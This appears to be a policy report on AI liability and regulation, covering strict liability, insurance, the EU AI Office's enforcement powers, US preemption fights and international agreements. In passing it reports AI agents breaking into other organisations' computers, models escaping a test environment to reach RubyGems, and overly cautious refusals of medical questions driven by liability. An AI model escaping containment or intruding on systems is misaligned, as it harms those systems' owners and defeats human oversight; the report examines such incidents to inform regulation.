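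**Strict liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes extending it to advanced AI, so that juries would not have to work out from current research what counts as reasonable care. The developer would still have to estimate the risk of harm, but it would pay for its own mistakes. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm rather than stolen data. Strict liability might also lead a developer to withdraw services that do more good than harm, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. The case for strict liability is much stronger for agents that break into other people's computers than for answers about medicine.

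Compulsory insurance ensures that some money is available, and an insurer can demand precautions before it sells a policy. American nuclear plants must carry about $500 million of private cover and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. AI risk is harder to price. For a $200 million loss, an insurer that puts the yearly chance at 0.1% needs a premium of at least $200,000, while one that puts it at 3% needs at least $6 million. Claims Journal has reported growing interest among insurers in excluding AI from their policies, and if no insurer sold cover, requiring it would amount to a ban.

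### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a developer may be liable for harm caused by its model inside someone else's product.

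A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. The main weakness of negligence law is that uncertainty favours the company, and these rules address it better than any of the American proposals except strict liability.

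But the directive may offer less protection against harm from a chatbot's words than its coverage of software suggests. Its recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer will argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is also information, while a victim will argue that the software that produced it was defective. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, damage to reputation and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

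### Harm that damages do not prevent

The threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when a harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $200 million to cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would spare the public $1 billion in harm on average, but it would spare the developer only 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million, so the developer saves money by skipping it. Strict liability does not change this, and insurance helps only up to the policy's limit. If an anonymous person misuses an open-weight model, the only party left to sue may be a developer that did not control the use. Rules that apply before release therefore have to address the largest risks.

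Settlements limit what other companies and victims learn from a case. A company can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so the published rulings may make the law look more favourable to developers than it is. A family that needs money or privacy has good reason to settle, and the law should not force it to keep suing. Courts could still require the parties to disclose any safety changes the company agreed to make, while keeping the family's details private.

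Like fines for missed harms, damages can push a developer to make its model refuse useful requests, such as questions about epilepsy medicine. Hand's formula can account for this if courts count lost help as part of a precaution's burden. Avoiding $4 million in harm doesn't justify a filter that costs $2 million to run and deprives patients of $10 million worth of good advice. But the patients who received good advice are not in the courtroom, so a jury will learn how much it helped them only if the developer has measured this.

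## Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Apart from liability, which victims enforce by suing, most safeguards depend on a public authority that can make companies comply. The EU has given one office that job for general-purpose models. In the United States, Congress, the president and the states still disagree about which of them should regulate developers.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only authority that enforces the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also supervises systems that companies build on their own models, which would include ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as the furniture shop's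 assistant.

For the first year of these duties, the office had to rely on developers' cooperation. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to:

- demand information and documents
- demand access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a developer to reduce a risk
- impose fines
- have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where these discussions are not enough.

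The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules. Evaluators can ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so the developer can't learn the test by watching it. A developer cannot lawfully refuse the Commission, whereas METR had comparable access to Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it.

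The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. It must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer under evaluation can object to them. Checking for recent contracts is a sensible precaution, though many of the people who know these models best have recently worked with a developer.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of an infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

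The office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, but most of them have university posts. For comparison, the three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack alone and still left important questions open.

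### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

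Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 developers. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, because the EU's AI Office had already been in close contact with others.

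The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the Commission was asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

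OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. Constantin adds, citing Euronews, that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail and asked whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

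The office also learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of code packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the AI Act required. The missed report is a better test of the office's resolve than the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did report. If a missed report has no consequences, other developers will have less reason to file theirs.

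### Models still in the laboratory

The Commission's case against the two companies may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run. But Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, quotes this exemption in its analysis.

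The two texts are easiest to reconcile for a model that people in the EU can already use. Its developer has placed it on the market, so new tests do not count as pre-market testing, and the developer must continue to assess the model's risks. The exemption is a much stronger defence for a model that nobody outside the company has used. This matters in the Hugging Face case because, as Andrš notes, OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

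The Commission could argue that this model was already in use inside the company. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Apollo Research likewise reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the rules could apply to a model that helps OpenAI's engineers run a commercial service, but probably not to one that has only been tested.

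Article 2(8) also withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment does not fit that definition well, even though Hugging Face's computers are real-world systems.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no consensus on how far the office's powers extend to models that are not on sale, because the Act is built like a product law. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases, but a recall does nothing about a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin made a more useful suggestion to Soares, that regulators could restrict a model's internet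 access until the developer has fixed the fault.

The gap also exists outside Europe. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined frontier rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that unclear scope could let internal systems escape them. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. EU legislators could settle this by ending the exemption when a model gains access to anyone else's computers. Ordinary research would stay exempt, but a company could not avoid scrutiny of its most dangerous model just because that model was its newest.

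### How large a fine can be

Officials and newspapers usually give the maximum fine as 3% of annual turnover. The full rule, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it, is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €400 million, 3% is

0.03 × €400 million = €12 million

so the maximum is €15 million. For one with €20 billion, it is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

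The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, such as 15% for a company with a turnover of €100 million. These are ceilings, and the Commission must set a proportionate fine in each case.

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny by comparison. But even a €600 million fine deters a company only if it thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose the larger developer could save €30 million by not isolating its test agents. The maximum fine outweighs that saving only if the chance of paying it is above 5% (€30 million ÷ €600 million). More evaluators could raise that chance, so hiring them may deter violations better than raising the maximum would. For the smaller developer, the saving exceeds the largest possible fine, so the threat of losing the EU market has to be the main deterrent.

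### The December 2025 order

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, and its binding rules for frontier AI come from three states. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, only through a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 could therefore only tell federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws.

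The order's task force was to sue over state laws that the administration considers unconstitutional, already preempted or otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department was to list state laws it found too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose the broadband money left over after the networks were built. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard could displace state laws unless Congress clearly grants that power.

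The order's exceptions, such as the one for child safety, limit only the bill that the president's advisers were to draft. They do not prevent the task force from challenging a law on chatbots and children.

A lawsuit claiming that a state's frontier AI law improperly regulates companies in other states would face a difficult precedent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were in other states. California's SB 53 also applies the same rules to developers wherever they are based. A free-speech challenge may be more promising. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they treat categories such as hate speech. Safety tests are less political than hate speech policies, but a court would still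 have to decide how much a state can make a company publish.

### The FRONTIER Act and the next Congress

Congress can displace state laws directly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the period began then, Illinois's independent audits would be delayed from January 2028 to March 2030. The bill's verification duty covers only the very largest developers, so many companies covered by the Illinois law would have no audit in the meantime.

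The preemption clause reduced support for the bill among safety advocates and some Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. Revisions in November would keep stricter state laws in force, making the federal rules a minimum. This would remove the main objection to the clause, but companies would lose much of what they wanted from a federal law, because new state laws could still add to their duties.

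As a compromise, Congress could override state law only on subjects where the federal law imposes its own duty. Federal incident reports would then replace state ones, while Illinois could keep its audit requirement for companies that federal law doesn't require to be audited. Congress would also have to decide whether states may still sue under general laws. California's case against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so a clause that overrides only state laws on frontier AI might not affect it.

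Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold majorities in both houses, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Two Democrats and a Republican are forming a House caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Newsweek also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. This support is encouraging for legislators but gives them little guidance, because people who want guardrails may disagree about which rules to adopt.

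The president can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. In September Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. A federal law in 2027 therefore probably needs either his consent or many Republican votes. That gives supporters of preemption more influence than one would expect from the election result.

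### Fifty rulebooks or one

The practical argument against separate state laws is that each adds cost without necessarily adding safety. If ten states each required their own $2 million audit, the total of $20 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 4% for one with $500 million. The smaller company would have less money for testing, and ten auditors would ask its staff much the same questions. Only Illinois currently requires an audit, however, and states could avoid most of the duplication by accepting one another's audits.

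A more basic objection is that state laws can bind people who never voted for the legislators who wrote them. A developer usually finds it easier to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere than to offer a different model in each state, so California's legislators can set rules for people in Texas. The Constitution gives Congress authority over commerce between states, and AI models are sold nationally from the first day.

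The main argument for letting states regulate first is that they have acted and Congress has not. They can also correct one another's mistakes. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois then added the audit that the other two lacked. States acted first on data breaches too. In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. By 2018 every state had a similar law, but Congress had still not passed a general one. Companies disliked the variations but learned to comply with them. People in the last states to act had often benefited already, because companies tended to notify customers nationwide.

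The three frontier laws seem to be having a similar effect. Crowell & Moring considers the laws' core duties close enough for a developer to run a single compliance programme, and calls the result a de facto national framework. OpenAI used nearly the same words when it endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, the company released a governance framework designed to match all three laws.

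This is good evidence that companies can treat the three laws as one standard, which weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier models. It is weaker evidence that the standard makes anyone safer, because OpenAI may find it easy to support laws that mostly let developers write their own plans, and a law firm has an interest in telling clients that the rules matter. The patchwork complaint is stronger for chatbots, where state laws differ more.

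Only public officials can enforce most of the state frontier duties, because none of the three laws lets an injured person sue over a missing framework or a late report. A strict law may therefore be enforced little in a state whose attorney general is busy. States share this problem with the EU's office, but have smaller penalties to compensate for weak enforcement.

### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

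Countries elsewhere have combined stronger and weaker powers in different ways.

| | Main authority | Duties specific to AI | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and recall |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, with other agencies | Pass a security assessment and register before launch | Suspension of the service |
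| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Label AI content and manage the largest models' risks | Fine of about $20,000 |
| Japan | A government headquarters led by the prime minister | Cooperate with government policy | No fine |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators | No general AI law at the end of 2025 | Penalties under other laws |

China regulates AI through agency measures instead of one comprehensive law, which lets officials respond quickly. Their rules on AI companions, published in April 2026, took effect three months later. But companies have little prospect of overturning such measures in court. The government had an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it. On November 3, 2026, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China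 fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards would go beyond the present focus on what public chatbots may produce and could cover models in training, where the EU's powers are in doubt.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers AI in fields such as health care and hiring, labeling, and the safety of very large models, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The safety duties apply to models that reach 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California, and meet other conditions. The maximum fine of 30 million won is small for a global developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

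Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses, advise companies and publish what it finds. Companies that want Japanese customers and public contracts have a reputation to protect, but an anonymous person who alters an open-weight model does not. Japan can still prosecute such a person under its existing criminal law.

The British government promised in 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. It has instead built up the AI Security Institute, which has expertise but no general power to demand access to models. The EU has that power, though its staff is small. Britain and the EU would both gain from sharing evaluations, if developers' confidentiality terms allowed it.

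### The Paris Call and international rules

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

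The most useful part of the Paris Call is its promise of shared alerts. If one developer's agents find a way out of a common testing tool, its competitors can close the same gap before their own agents use it. But the Call sets no deadline, so a signatory can send its alert months later and still claim to have kept its word. The Call could have borrowed the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches without asking its European signatories to accept anything new.

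The United Nations has concentrated on evidence and discussion. *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (Forster, 2026) describes the UN's 40-member scientific panel as an advisory body. The panel presented preliminary findings just before governments met in Geneva on July 6 and 7 for the first global dialogue on AI governance, according to a United Nations transcript. In November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026), but he has no power to make them do it.

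The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, commits countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each country decide how to apply those principles to private companies and does not cover national security, so it sets no common test for frontier models.

International rules remain voluntary mainly because the countries with the strongest models believe they would lose the most from limits. Speaker Johnson told reporters in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about losing ground to the United States. According to Newsweek, Dario Amodei has said he would accept a verifiable pause if it were global and included China, but he considers that unlikely.

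Checking compliance with an international AI agreement is hard. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant enriches, and they could in principle count the chips in a large data centre. But a developer can copy a finished model's weights onto a few drives, and a chip count does not show whether the model is safe. Countries could begin with agreements that need little inspection and don't slow anyone down, such as a fixed deadline for warning one another when a model has broken into outside systems. A country would benefit from these warnings even if it distrusted the others on everything else.
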